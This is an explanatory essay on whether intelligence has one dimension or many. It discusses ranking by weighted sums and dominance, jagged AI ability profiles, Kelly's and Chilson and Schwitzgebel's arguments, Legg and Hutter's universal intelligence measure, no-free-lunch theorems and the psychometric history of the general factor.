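# Whether intelligence has many dimensions, and whether AI can be stronger than people in some abilities and weaker in others

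## What it means for intelligence to have one dimension or many

Intelligence is a broad name for the abilities to learn, reason, remember, perceive and solve problems. Psychologists have tested these abilities in people for more than a century, and computer scientists have tried since the 1950s to build machines that have them. Researchers in both fields disagree about whether intelligence is a single quantity or a set of separate abilities, in which one mind can be stronger in some and weaker in others. If it is a single quantity, an artificial intelligence (AI) system that overtakes people overtakes them at everything. But if the abilities are separate, as the writer Kevin Kelly has argued, a system could prove theorems better than most mathematicians and still forget what its user told it the day before.

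A system's ability profile lists its scores on separate abilities without averaging them. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives such profiles for two of OpenAI's language models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025. Its ten abilities come from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, the account of human abilities behind most modern intelligence tests. Each ability is worth up to ten points. GPT-5 got 10 for mathematics, 10 for reading and writing, 4 for working memory and 0 for long-term memory storage, the ability to retain new information from recent experience. Its total was 57 out of 100. Newer models have replaced both, but the GPT-5 profile is still a useful example.

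People who call intelligence multidimensional may be making any of three claims. The logical claim is that nobody can rank all minds overall without deciding how much each ability counts. The statistical claim is that test scores vary in several independent ways across many people or AI models, so a high score on one test may not help predict the score on another. The causal claim is that a teacher or an engineer can improve one ability without changing the others. Evidence for one of these claims often doesn't support the others.

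### Ranking minds by several abilities

In *Multidimensional Adjectives*, the philosophers D'Ambrosio and Hedden study words whose use depends on several dimensions, such as "healthy", "athletic" and "intelligent". One person may have a better heart and another better joints. To call either one healthier overall, a speaker needs a rule that combines the separate rankings into one. The simplest such rule is a weighted sum, which multiplies each score by a weight and adds the results.

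Take three systems and two abilities, say verbal reasoning and spatial reasoning, each marked out of ten.

| System | Verbal | Spatial | Equal weights | Weights of 0.3 and 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 3 | 6.0 | 4.8 |
| B | 5 | 6 | 5.5 | 5.7 |
| C | 10 | 7 | 8.5 | 7.9 |

With equal weights, A ranks above B. If the weight shifts towards spatial reasoning until the verbal weight is below 3/7, or about 0.43, B ranks above A. The scores don't determine which weights to use.

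The units matter as much as the weights. Suppose a tester rescales the spatial test so that it is marked out of 20. A now has 9 and 6, B has 5 and 12, and equal weights put B ahead by 8.5 to 7.5, though neither system has changed. A weighted sum makes sense only if a point on one test is comparable with a point on the other. Sometimes no such comparison is possible, because one dimension can be measured and another allows only a ranking. *Multidimensional Concepts and Disparate Scale Types* discusses Anna Khmelnitskaya's theorem that seemingly plausible conditions for combining such mixed scales contradict one another.

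C escapes all of this. It beats A on both abilities and B on both abilities, so it comes first under any positive weights and in any units. One system dominates another if it is at least as good in every listed ability and better in at least one. So the logical claim is correct about A and B, and it does nothing to rule out C. *Intelligence can have as many dimensions as anyone likes, and a system could still be better than people at every one of them.*

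Dominance becomes less likely as the list of abilities grows, because a single shortfall rules it out. If the list includes sense of smell, for example, no human dominates a dog. Someone who claims that no machine will ever be better than people "at everything" can make that true by lengthening the list, but this makes the claim uninteresting. The list should include only abilities that matter for the question at hand.

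D'Ambrosio and Hedden find it implausible to treat two people as unranked whenever neither dominates, since most pairs of people would then have no answer as to who is healthier or more athletic. They lean towards treating such comparisons as vague. In a given conversation, several ways of weighting the dimensions are reasonable. If they all agree, the comparison is true without qualification, and if they disagree, it is indeterminate. For example, A is more intelligent than B if the reasonable weights for verbal ability run from 0.45 to 0.55, but the comparison is indeterminate if they run from 0.3 to 0.55.

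Counting wins, so that A beats B if it is ahead on more dimensions, avoids the need for weights but may not produce a consistent ranking. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) tested this method on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks used to score AI models, covering 57 academic subjects. It compared models by accuracy, speed and brevity of answer. On formal logic, GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5 on two of the three measures, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 on two, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on two, so the ranking was circular. The paper found such circles in 51 of the 57 subjects. Averaging each model's rank positions removes the circles, but adding one weak model to the comparison can then swap two models near the top, which happened in 44 subjects.

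These oddities reflect a theorem, originally about voting, that the economist Kenneth Arrow proved around 1950. When there are three or more candidates, no method of combining rankings alone can meet all five of these modest conditions: it handles every possible pattern of rankings, yields one consistent order, respects unanimity, compares two candidates without regard to a third, and lets no single voter dictate. For abilities, the natural way to avoid the problem is to use amounts as well as rankings, but that again requires choosing weights. Gordienko and colleagues suggest the problem may also be avoided because real rankings may never form the patterns that cause it. In 1,426 of the 3,486 combinations of models and measures they tested, the rankings in every subject had a structure that guarantees a consistent order. Their measures mix accuracy with cost, so they are not quite abilities,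 but the same arithmetic applies to both.

In a weighted sum, a strength can also offset a weakness. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects to this because a mind that retains nothing is badly impaired, however much mathematics it can do. He recomputed the GPT-5 profile using kinds of average that punish low scores increasingly severely. The ordinary average comes to 58 percent in his paper, one point above the total that Hendrycks and colleagues give. The geometric mean, which multiplies scores together, gives 16 percent, and only because he replaced the zero for memory storage with a tiny number; a true zero would have made the result zero. His own summary measure, which averages over a range of such rules, gives 24 percent. The same ten scores can therefore place GPT-5 more than halfway to a person or less than a quarter of the way, depending on how they are combined.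 Which method is better depends on whether the task needs all ten abilities at once or only a few, and that can't be determined from the profile alone.

### What correlations between abilities add

If everyone in a population who was ahead of someone else on verbal scores was also ahead of them on spatial scores, and vice versa, every pair would look like C and A. Dominance would settle each comparison without weights. The logical claim would still hold for possible minds, but it would never make people in that population hard to rank.

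People's scores on different mental tests all correlate positively across a population, a pattern psychologists call the positive manifold. The correlations are not perfect, but psychologists can use them to compute a single statistical variable that accounts for much of the shared variation. This variable is called a general factor, or g in people. Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory combines one general dimension with many specific ones, with g at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and memory beneath it, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom. The positive correlations may be why the everyday word "intelligent" works as well as it does. D'Ambrosio and Hedden remark that a person with extremely high verbal intelligence and extremely poor spatial reasoning is unlikely, so speakers seldom have to decide whether to call such a person intelligent.

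However, a correlation measured in people need not hold for machines. In a passage quoted by Metz (2026) in *How 'jagged intelligence' can reframe the AI debate*, Andrej Karpathy, one of the founding researchers at OpenAI, wrote that human knowledge and problem-solving are "all highly correlated" and improve together from birth to adulthood, whereas language models do some things extremely well and fail badly at others. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* similarly argues that skill at one task often predicts skill at similar tasks in people, but not in AI. If that is right, an examiner who infers from a model's legal essay that it can also count the pages is applying a pattern observed in people to a system that may not follow it.

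AI models could still have a general factor of their own, but they are a different population and have to be measured separately. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) calls it somewhat surprising that AI researchers have argued about "general intelligence" largely without reference to the psychology literature, which already defines the phrase.

### Building abilities separately

People with strong arms tend to have strong legs, yet anyone can train their arms and neglect their legs. Abilities can therefore be strongly correlated in a population even if each can be improved separately. The same could be true of AI. If every company trains its newest model on more of everything, scores on all tests will rise together, even though an engineer could have raised just one.

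Current training methods give the causal claim some support. In one of them, reinforcement learning, a system attempts many problems and the training program strengthens whatever led to good results. Metz reports that this works well for mathematics and programming, where a machine can check the answer, and less well for creative writing or philosophy, where good and bad are harder to define. Karpathy's *2025 LLM Year in Review* describes such training as a major new stage in building language models (quoted in Willison, 2025) and concludes that models "spike" in ability near the subjects where answers can be checked (quoted on hsu.cy, 2025). *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, by Morris, Altman and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026), suggests as a hypothesis to test that training towards specific goals may make a profile more uneven, and that more varied text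 in the earlier stages may smooth it.

If developers can train abilities one at a time, they can also train a weak one. Different training might close gaps that come from the choice of training, so the causal claim explains why abilities are uneven but doesn't imply that they will stay uneven.

### Human level, general intelligence and superintelligence

Judging whether a system is ahead of people or behind them requires a human baseline, which is the measured score of a stated group of people on a benchmark. The answer depends on which group is chosen. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) warns against assuming a single human level, and points out that a sample including people of all ages and states of health sets an easier target than a sample of educated, healthy adults.

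Morris and colleagues compare a model with people by subtracting the human average from the model's score and dividing by the human standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely people's scores spread. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.2 on a mathematics competition where the human average was 6.24 and the standard deviation 3.5, which puts it 1.99 standard deviations above the average. On a set of visual puzzles, it scored 1.02 standard deviations below the human average. People also have strengths and weaknesses, so Morris and colleagues call a model jagged only to the extent that its pattern of strengths and weaknesses differs from the human one. In this sense, an uneven profile is one that differs markedly from that of a stated human group.

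Gemini 3 Pro, the next model, scored 2.29 above the average in mathematics and 0.47 above it on the puzzles. The example shows how an AI can be uneven and still be better than people at everything on the list. It illustrates the method but proves little about Gemini, because it covers only two tasks and compares the model with competition entrants in mathematics but with ordinary people on the puzzles.

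The familiar labels for AI systems differ mainly in how much of the profile they cover:

- Narrow AI is a system that performs well at one task or a small group of tasks, such as a chess program.
- Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system with abilities about as broad as a person's; for Hendrycks and colleagues, it must match or exceed the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult.
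- Superintelligence is a system that exceeds human abilities across most or all fields.

Whether an AI system with uneven abilities meets a definition can depend on a single word or phrase. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) observes that such a system fails the well-educated-adult definition, which requires parity in every ability. OpenAI's definition requires systems to outperform people at "most economically valuable work", and "most" allows for gaps. In the United States, Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines superintelligence as matching or exceeding human performance across "a broad range" of domains, so a system could qualify and still be worse than a child at something.

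*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes profiling AI systems on ten mental faculties and singles out any system that scores above the human median in all ten. Fewer than half of the people in a sample would meet that standard, because only half beat the median on any one faculty. The share depends on how strongly the faculties correlate.

### Where the word "jagged" comes from

"Jagged", the usual word for unevenness in AI, dates from September 2023, when Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, reported an experiment with management consultants who used GPT-4. According to Harvard's Digital Data Design Institute's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026), the paper was formally published only in March 2026, long after the phrase had spread. The frontier is the boundary of what AI can do. Toner's *Taking Jaggedness Seriously* explains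 that, among tasks that seem about equally hard to people, some fall well inside the boundary and others fall outside it.

The term "jagged intelligence" came the following summer. O'Toole (2026), in *Phrase*, a posting to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, traces it to a message by Karpathy on 25 July 2024. Karpathy wanted a word for how the best language models could solve complex mathematics problems but give the wrong answer when asked whether 9.11 or 9.9 is bigger. Three minutes later Ethan Mollick, who co-wrote the 2023 paper, replied that his team had already called this the jagged frontier. Karpathy conceded that he might have come across the phrase before.

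The meaning of "jaggedness" has changed slightly. In 2023 the surprise was that people could not predict where AI would fail from their intuitions about difficulty. MIT Sloan's *What is the jagged AI frontier?* keeps this element of surprise by using the word "nonintuitive", while Morris and colleagues define jaggedness as a measured distance from a human baseline. A profile could be jagged by their measure without surprising anyone who has read the scores.

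The word also leaves open where AI is heading. In One Useful Thing's *The Shape of AI*, Mollick compares two drawings. Tomas Pueyo's shows the jagged boundary growing until even its low points lie beyond human ability, which is system C. Colin Fraser's shows AI that is superhuman in some areas but never covers the rest of what people do, which is closer to system A. Mollick leans towards Fraser's drawing, mainly because language models do not permanently learn from new tasks, though he accepts that a company may suddenly fix a weakness.

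The consequences for safety are just as unsettled. Morris and colleagues worry that a system with great technical skill and little grasp of context could cause accidents. They also think that a system with large gaps may depend on people to carry out complex plans, which would lower the risk of loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. Deciding between these possibilities takes evidence rather than definitions. The first question is whether people, animals and machines can be strong in one ability and weak in another. The second is whether AI systems have uneven profiles now, when the same tests measure them and people. If they do, the third is whether that unevenness makes a mix of different minds more robust, or an AI system safer.

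## Arguments for and against ranking minds on one scale

Kevin Kelly made the best-known case against a single scale in April 2017, in an essay called *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, on his blog The Technium. He was answering forecasts that AI would soon be so much smarter than people that it would take over. The forecasters, he wrote, treat intelligence like loudness, with a small animal at the quiet end, a genius at the loud end and room beyond for something louder still. His argument against this runs as follows:

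1. Intelligence consists of many kinds of thinking, such as deduction, spatial reasoning and long-term memory, and a mind can have more or less of each.
2. Nobody has a measure that combines them into one amount. No zoologist can put a parrot, a dolphin, a horse, a squirrel and an octopus in order of intelligence.
3. So the phrase "smarter than humans" is meaningless.

*Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a post on the blog of Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy, takes no side on whether intelligence has one dimension or many, but argues that "smarter than humans" can have a clear meaning even if it has many. Playing center field in baseball takes running, throwing, accurate hitting, powerful hitting and a good eye for which pitches to leave alone. Every major league center fielder is far better than the post's author at all of these, and so is a better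 center fielder however the skills are weighted. In the same way, a machine that dominated humans, meaning that it was better than them in every dimension of intelligence, would be smarter than humans.

A reader commenting on the post fairly asks whether we understand the components of intelligence as well as coaches understand the skills of center field, which they can measure. We probably don't, and that would make dominance hard to verify. But this doesn't help Kelly much, because someone who can't list the abilities also can't know that people will stay ahead in one of them.

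In most comparisons between two minds, each is better at something. Kelly's example is the squirrel, which he says can remember the locations of several thousand acorns for years. No person can do that, so people are not better than squirrels at everything. The computer scientist Stuart Russell replies in *Human Compatible* (2019) that comparing an animal with humans can still be meaningful when the animal leads in one ability. That seems right, because otherwise nobody could call people smarter than squirrels, and we would need another word for the difference that gives people far more control over squirrels' woods than squirrels have over towns.

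Kelly also makes an engineering argument that doesn't depend on what "smarter" means. Everything made or born involves trade-offs, he says, so a mind that does everything can't do each thing as well as a specialist. He concludes that no single AI will do everything better than people do. After 200 years of industry, machines as a class can outrun and outlift anyone, but no single machine beats an average person at everything that person does.

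The trade-offs are real, but a system could beat people at everything without matching the best specialist machines, because people are generalists too and face trade-offs of their own. A good decathlete loses to the champion sprinter and the champion shot-putter but still beats nearly everyone else at all ten events. Software can also get much of the benefit of specialist machines by passing a chess position to a chess program and a sum to a calculator. The history of physical machines suggests that an all-round machine is hard to build, or hasn't been worth the cost, but doesn't show that one is impossible.

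### Familiar and strange intelligence

The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, offer a more careful version of Kelly's argument. Their target is what they call the linear model, on which all intelligent beings have a place, at least roughly, on one line from less to more intelligent. AI then moves along the line from narrow AI, past the human level, to superintelligence. Forecasts of an exponential "intelligence explosion" need such a line too, because a growth curve must have something on its vertical axis. Against this they argue:

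1. Intelligence is the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments.
2. There are enormously many possible goals and environments, and a system can do well with some and badly with others.
3. Nobody can sort and weight all of these without making arbitrary choices.
4. So nobody can reduce intelligence to one number without making arbitrary choices.

The argument against a single scale depends mainly on the claim that the choice of tasks and weights is arbitrary. Two testers with different lists of tasks and equally sensible weights can give the same system very different scores. Counting only what people are good at doesn't solve this, since it favors one species. People achieve their goals in a small range of environments and would fail almost at once in the deep sea or in interstellar space. They can't sense electric fields in water or work out a hundred digits of pi in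 their heads.

Instead of ranking minds on one scale, as the linear model does, Chilson and Schwitzgebel ask how much a mind resembles ours. They call an intelligence "familiar" if it behaves as people do, or if it gets its results by the same inner processes. They consider AI a "strange" intelligence, which can combine superhuman insight with mistakes that few people would make. On the linear model, an image-recognition program that takes a strawberry for a toy poodle looks hopeless, because no person would do that. Chilson and Schwitzgebel think the mistake reveals only a blind spot, much as optical illusions reveal blind spots in people. By the same reasoning, a high score on an IQ test doesn't show that an AI has the other abilities that may go with such a score in people.

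Chilson and Schwitzgebel start from philosopher Susan Schneider's term "savant systems", which she uses for AI, including chatbots such as ChatGPT, that is far ahead of people in some abilities and far behind in others. They warn that many autistic people find the idea of a "savant" deeply problematic. Schneider contrasts savant systems with "strict AGI", which nobody could tell from a normal human by its performance on ordinary mental tasks. To turn a chatbot into strict AGI, developers would have to fix its weaknesses and also weaken its strengths. Companies have little reason to do that, so AI may become superintelligent without ever passing through a humanlike stage. People waiting for that stage as a warning could be caught off guard.

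Schneider's point is good, but it holds even if there is a single scale. Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare progress to climbing a mountain, where everyone who reaches the summit has passed the three-quarter mark, though not by the same path. An AI could likewise reach a human's overall level with a quite different mix of abilities. Rejecting the scale itself requires the argument about arbitrary weights.

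Arbitrary weights matter only when different weights give different answers. Chilson and Schwitzgebel accept that chess programs and self-driving cars are narrower than people "by almost any plausible metric of narrowness". They can make this overall comparison because the plausible metrics agree. The four steps above don't rule out that the metrics might one day agree in the other direction, because a system outperforms people on every task they care about.

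They predict that people will probably keep some strengths that machines lack, as long as AI is built differently from a brain. This is a separate claim that needs its own support. A difference in design is a good reason to expect AI to make different mistakes from people, but a weaker reason to expect it to make more. For example, a pocket calculator works nothing like a person doing sums, yet people aren't better than it at any kind of sum.

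Part of the dispute disappears if ranking minds is kept separate from measuring the distances between them. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* uses football as an example. Zinedine Zidane was better than an average professional, who is better than a child in a playground, but there is no unit of footballing ability for measuring the two gaps. Similarly, a pupil who gets six out of ten on a maths test is probably better at maths than one who gets four, but it would be absurd to call her 50 percent better. "Smarter than humans" is a claim about order, which can be roughly right even if the scale is poor, whereas "ten times smarter" and "improving exponentially" depend on measuring distance. Kelly's case is stronger here, because when he asked AI experts in 2017 for evidence that intelligence was growing exponentially, they agreed that they had no measure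 of intelligence.

### Legg and Hutter's formula

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter tried to avoid choosing tasks by including every task that a computer could run. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007) they start from an informal definition, that intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turn it into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

- π is the agent, meaning any rule that chooses the next action on the basis of everything that has happened so far. A program can be an agent, and so can a person at a keyboard.
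- μ is an environment, which receives the agent's actions and sends back observations and rewards. In one of their examples, a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads and wins a dollar for each correct guess. The sum (Σ) covers every environment that a computer can simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
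- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.

The environments must be weighted unequally, because there are infinitely many of them and equal weights would add up to infinity. Legg and Hutter base their weights on Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the facts. For example, most people who see the numbers 2, 4, 6, 8 expect 10 next. A more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58, but examiners mark 10 as the right answer. Because simple environments get more weight, agents that expect simple patterns do better on average.

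This weighting has a large effect, since an environment that takes 20 bits to describe counts 1,024 times as much as one that takes 30. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, does extremely well in the chess environment and badly in nearly all others, and chess is complex enough to have little weight. Legg and Hutter therefore rank Deep Blue below a very crude program that keeps a table of which action has brought the best reward after each observation, takes that action 90 percent of the time and otherwise acts at random.

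That ranking makes sense if intelligence means breadth, but *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) objects that environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less determine the score almost completely, even though almost all environments are more complex than that. The measure is also unsuitable for testing real agents directly, as *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) concedes, because no program can calculate K in general. Legg and Hutter couldn't say where people would rank. They suggest that people might not score much higher than some learning programs, because human brains are so specialized for the human senses.

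A single score also doesn't show what an agent is good at. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report that Legg and Hutter co-wrote, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) point out that two agents with similar scores may be good at very different things. The exception is the maximum score, which belongs to AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter defined and that no computer could run in full. AIXI has the highest weighted average reward across all environments, but it doesn't earn the highest reward in every one.

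### Choosing the reference machine

The length of the shortest program depends on the computer that runs it. Legg and Hutter's formula assumes a reference machine, an idealized general-purpose computer able to imitate any other, but it doesn't specify which of the infinitely many such machines to use. If the machine had the rules of chess built in, so that a single bit could call them up, chess would have a weight of one half, and Deep Blue would rank above the crude program.

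Mathematicians often ignore the choice of machine when they measure complexity, because switching machines changes any program's length by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a translator between the two. For a very long program, this hardly matters. In Legg and Hutter's formula, however, the length is an exponent, so a translator of 100 bits can change an environment's weight by a factor of up to 2^100, or about 1 followed by 30 zeros. Legg and Hutter admitted that changing the machine could reorder agents, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents and simple machines.

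Eight years later, Hutter helped to prove how much the score can depend on the choice of reference machine. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, start with any program, for instance one that answers "no" to everything. They then construct an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent does exactly what this program would do. If the agent ever departs from the program, the reward drops to zero permanently. They choose a reference machine that gives this environment half of the weight and leaves very little for the rest, so an agent rarely benefits from doing anything except saying "no". Using this construction, they show that a suitable machine can bring any computable agent arbitrarily close to the top score, and can bring AIXI, built for a different machine, arbitrarily close to the bottom. They call the measure "entirely subjective".

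These machines are contrived, and measures based on two ordinary programming languages might well both rank a person above a thermostat. But nobody has found a principled way to exclude the contrived machines. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) considers allowing only machines that a standard machine can imitate with a short program, but notes that someone would then have to choose the standard machine. Legg and Hutter's measure is therefore still open to Chilson and Schwitzgebel's charge, because it moves the arbitrary choice from the list of tasks to the language that describes them. Genewein and colleagues mention the option of counting only tasks of current and future human interest. That gives up on a universal scale, but it suits the narrower question of whether AI can overtake people.

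### The no-free-lunch theorems

The no-free-lunch theorems, of which David Wolpert and William Macready published a well-known version in 1997, show that every method does equally well when its results are averaged equally over all possible problems of a given kind. Weighting all those problems equally, which may seem fair if any unequal weighting is arbitrary, therefore can't rank one method above another.

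Suppose a forecaster sees three binary digits and has to predict the fourth. Each opening of three can be followed by either 0 or 1, so any rule for predicting the last digit is right in exactly 8 of the 16 possible sequences. If all 16 are equally likely, a forecaster who continues obvious patterns does no better than one who always bets against them.

Now suppose the four tidy sequences (0000, 1111, 0101 and 1010) are each three times as likely as any of the other twelve. The forecaster who continues patterns is right two thirds of the time, and the one who bets against them one third. Legg and Hutter's weights have the same effect on a larger scale, which is why their agents don't all get the same score.

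The theorems imply that no system, human or artificial, can be better than the rest when every conceivable problem counts equally. But they still allow an AI to be at least as good as people at everything people care about. The world is full of patterns, and a system's successes in predicting them can be offset by failures on patternless sequences that nobody wants to predict.

Leike and Hutter proved that no agent dominates any other if the list of tasks includes every environment that a computer can simulate. Wherever two agents would act differently, someone can write an environment that rewards one agent's choice and punishes the other's from then on. On this list, then, a chess champion doesn't dominate a program that answers "no" to everything.

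### LeCun and Hassabis on general intelligence

The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports that two of the best-known people in AI quarreled publicly over this old question in December 2025. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that there is "no such thing as general intelligence". He argued that people think of themselves as general only because they don't notice how specialized they are. For example, he said people are terrible at chess because they don't have enough memory to search through the possible moves.

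Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called this "just plain incorrect" and said that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted the no-free-lunch point that any finite system must specialize to some degree. But he argued that brains and today's large AI models are general because, in theory, they could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. On chess, he said it was amazing that people had invented the game at all.

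LeCun and Hassabis disagree less than their tone suggests. LeCun is comparing people with every conceivable task, and by that standard people are certainly specialized. Hassabis is describing what a system could learn if it had no practical limits. Kelly had already answered that idea in his essay, where he pointed out that no real computer has infinite memory or time, and that two machines that are equivalent in theory can be very unequal in practice. Hassabis's standard is also very easy to meet. With unlimited time and memory, a cheap laptop running the right learning program would meet it, so the standard is of little use for ranking real minds.

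LeCun's view also doesn't imply that people will stay ahead of AI. Two months later he co-authored *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026). He and his co-authors argue that researchers should give up AGI as a goal and aim for AI that can learn to exceed humans at anything important that humans can do, and that can also do tasks humans can't. A system could meet this definition without exceeding humans at everything at once, since it only has to be able to learn each skill. The target is still very ambitious, although they reject the idea of general intelligence.

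### Whether unevenness comes from the comparison

Genewein and colleagues define artificial superintelligence as superhuman ability across virtually all tasks of human interest, so they think that dominance, or something near it, is possible. They list as an open research question whether the unevenness of today's AI is "a fundamental theoretical property, or an artifact of comparing against human performance".

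The view that jaggedness is an artifact of the chosen baseline has some merit. Morris and colleagues measure jaggedness as a departure from the human pattern, so the average person is smooth by definition. If the baseline were a language model, people would look jagged, because they are much slower at reading and arithmetic and much better with their hands.

The no-free-lunch theorems give some support to the case against ranking minds on one scale. If every finite system has to specialize, then systems with different designs and training will probably have different strengths. But the theorems don't establish how large the differences must be, or that any of them must affect tasks people care about.

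One way to make progress would be to look for unevenness that doesn't depend on a human baseline. A system that could multiply any two ten-digit numbers but often failed with three-digit ones would seem odd to any observer, because a three-digit number is a ten-digit number with zeros in front. By contrast, a robot that solves olympiad problems but can't fold a shirt seems odd to us because we find folding shirts easier.

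## What test scores of people and animals show

People who are strong in one mental ability tend to be strong in others. The English psychologist Charles Spearman published the classic evidence in 1904, much of it from a school that prepared boys for Harrow. For the boys there who took music lessons, he compared rankings in classics, French, English, mathematics, music and telling apart tones of nearly the same pitch. A correlation of 1 means that two rankings agree perfectly, and 0 means no tendency to agree. All 15 correlations between the six rankings were positive, from 0.40 for music and pitch to 0.83 for classics and French.

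Spearman was interested in the sizes of the correlations as well as their signs. If the six skills have only a general ability in common, the correlation between any two skills equals the first skill's correlation with that ability multiplied by the second's. So if classics depends on general ability more than mathematics does, classics should correlate more strongly than mathematics with each of the other four skills, and by the same ratio each time.

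| Skill | Correlation with classics | Correlation with mathematics | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 0.83 | 0.67 | 1.24 |
| English | 0.78 | 0.64 | 1.22 |
| Music | 0.63 | 0.51 | 1.24 |
| Pitch | 0.66 | 0.45 | 1.47 |

Three of the four ratios nearly match, and some scatter is normal with so few boys. Spearman concluded that all these skills draw on "one great common Intellective Function".

Some of Spearman's other evidence was weaker. Among 36 children at a village school, those with a better ear for pitch tended to get lower ratings from their teachers, a correlation of -0.25. The correlation rose to 0.41 only after he corrected for age and measurement error. Corrections that large would worry a modern reader. But psychologists have since found positive correlations in so many larger samples that Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik (2017), in *The evolution of general intelligence*,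 count the positive manifold among the most replicated findings in the study of individual differences.

The general factor typically accounts for 40 to 60 percent of the variation in people's intelligence test scores, according to Conway, Kovacs and colleagues (2021), in *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence*. One way to compute such a factor is principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of test scores that accounts for the most variation. If every pair of k tests correlates at r, that sum accounts for (1 + (k − 1) × r) / k of the variation. For ten tests that correlate at 0.4, the share is 46 percent. For ten unrelated tests, it would still be 10 percent, because each test contributes a tenth of the total variation.

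Even with correlations of this size, many people have uneven abilities. If scores on two tests follow bell curves and correlate at 0.4, about 37 percent of people are above average on one test and below average on the other. With no correlation, the share would be 50 percent. Spearman mentioned in a footnote that the best musician at the school was far from the top in his studies.

### Thurstone, Gardner and the hierarchy

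The American psychologist Louis Thurstone thought that a single factor hid too much. In 1938 he described the results of a large set of tests with seven "primary mental abilities": verbal comprehension, word fluency, number, space, memory, perceptual speed and reasoning. Spearman and Thurstone could interpret similar data so differently because several mathematical descriptions can fit the same correlations equally well. But people who were good at one of the seven abilities also tended to be good at the others, so a general factor could describe the correlations among the abilities themselves, and Thurstone came to accept it.

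The Cattell-Horn-Carroll hierarchy includes both Spearman's general factor and a list of abilities similar to Thurstone's. Raymond Cattell, who had studied under Spearman, separated fluid intelligence, which people use on unfamiliar problems, from crystallized intelligence, which draws on stored knowledge. A puzzle made of abstract shapes mostly tests fluid intelligence, and a vocabulary quiz mostly tests crystallized intelligence. John Horn added further broad abilities. In 1993 John Carroll published an analysis of more than 460 sets of test data, which gave the hierarchy its three levels.

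The general factor at the top of the hierarchy doesn't depend much on which tests a psychologist chooses. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* cites a finding that general factors from independently built sets of tests correlate above 0.95. Even so, Conway and colleagues regard the hierarchy as an excellent summary of how people's scores vary, not as a theory of how anyone thinks. Hendrycks and colleagues can therefore use its broad abilities as a checklist for AI without assuming that AI has a general factor.

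In *Frames of Mind* (1983), the Harvard psychologist Howard Gardner rejected the hierarchy and proposed seven separate intelligences: linguistic, logical-mathematical, spatial, musical, bodily, interpersonal (understanding others) and intrapersonal (understanding oneself). He later added an eighth, for recognizing plants, animals and other things in nature. He relied less on test scores than on cases such as child prodigies and people who lose one ability through brain damage but keep the rest.

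Test scores don't support the idea that Gardner's eight intelligences are independent. Beth Visser, Michael Ashton and Philip Vernon gave 200 adults two tests for each intelligence, and reported in 2006 that the linguistic, logical, spatial, naturalistic and interpersonal tests all depended heavily on a common factor. The musical, bodily and intrapersonal tests depended on it less. Gardner objected that such tests rely on language and logic even when they are meant to measure something else. He has a point about what tests cover, since Burkart and colleagues note that human test batteries usually leave out social understanding, and that researchers know little about how it relates to general ability. But a theory of separate intelligences needs tests that show people's scores for each one to be largely independent, and Gardner's supporters have yet to produce a convincing set.

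### A general factor without a general cause

A general factor can summarize many scores without causing any of them. *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* (van der Maas, Kan and colleagues, 2017) explains the difference by comparing thermometers with economic indexes. When several thermometers all read high, the temperature has caused the high readings. A price index also rises when many prices rise, but it doesn't cause them to rise.

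The British psychologist Godfrey Thomson argued from 1916 onwards, at first using dice, that scores can correlate positively with no general ability behind them. A simple version of his model works like this:

1. The mind contains 100 small, independent elements, which Thomson called bonds. A coin toss decides whether a person's version of each element is strong or weak.
2. Each test draws on 50 elements at random, and a person's score is the number of strong ones among them.
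3. Any two tests share about 25 elements, because each element in one test has an even chance of being in the other.
4. The correlation between the two tests is the number of shared elements divided by the number in each test. That is 25/50, or 0.5.

If one test uses a fraction p of the elements and another uses a fraction q, their expected correlation is √(p × q). A test that uses 80 percent of the elements and a test that uses 20 percent would correlate at 0.4. For ten tests that each use half the elements, a general factor would account for 55 percent of the variation, well within the range found in people. The formula also yields Spearman's constant ratios, because √p takes the place of a test's correlation with general ability.

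Tredoux (2025), in *A gaggle of g's*, objects that Thomson only divided general ability into parts. Any bond can help with any test, so someone with many strong bonds will tend to do well at everything. Tredoux also complains that Thomson never explained how a mind would find the right bonds for a problem or combine their effects.

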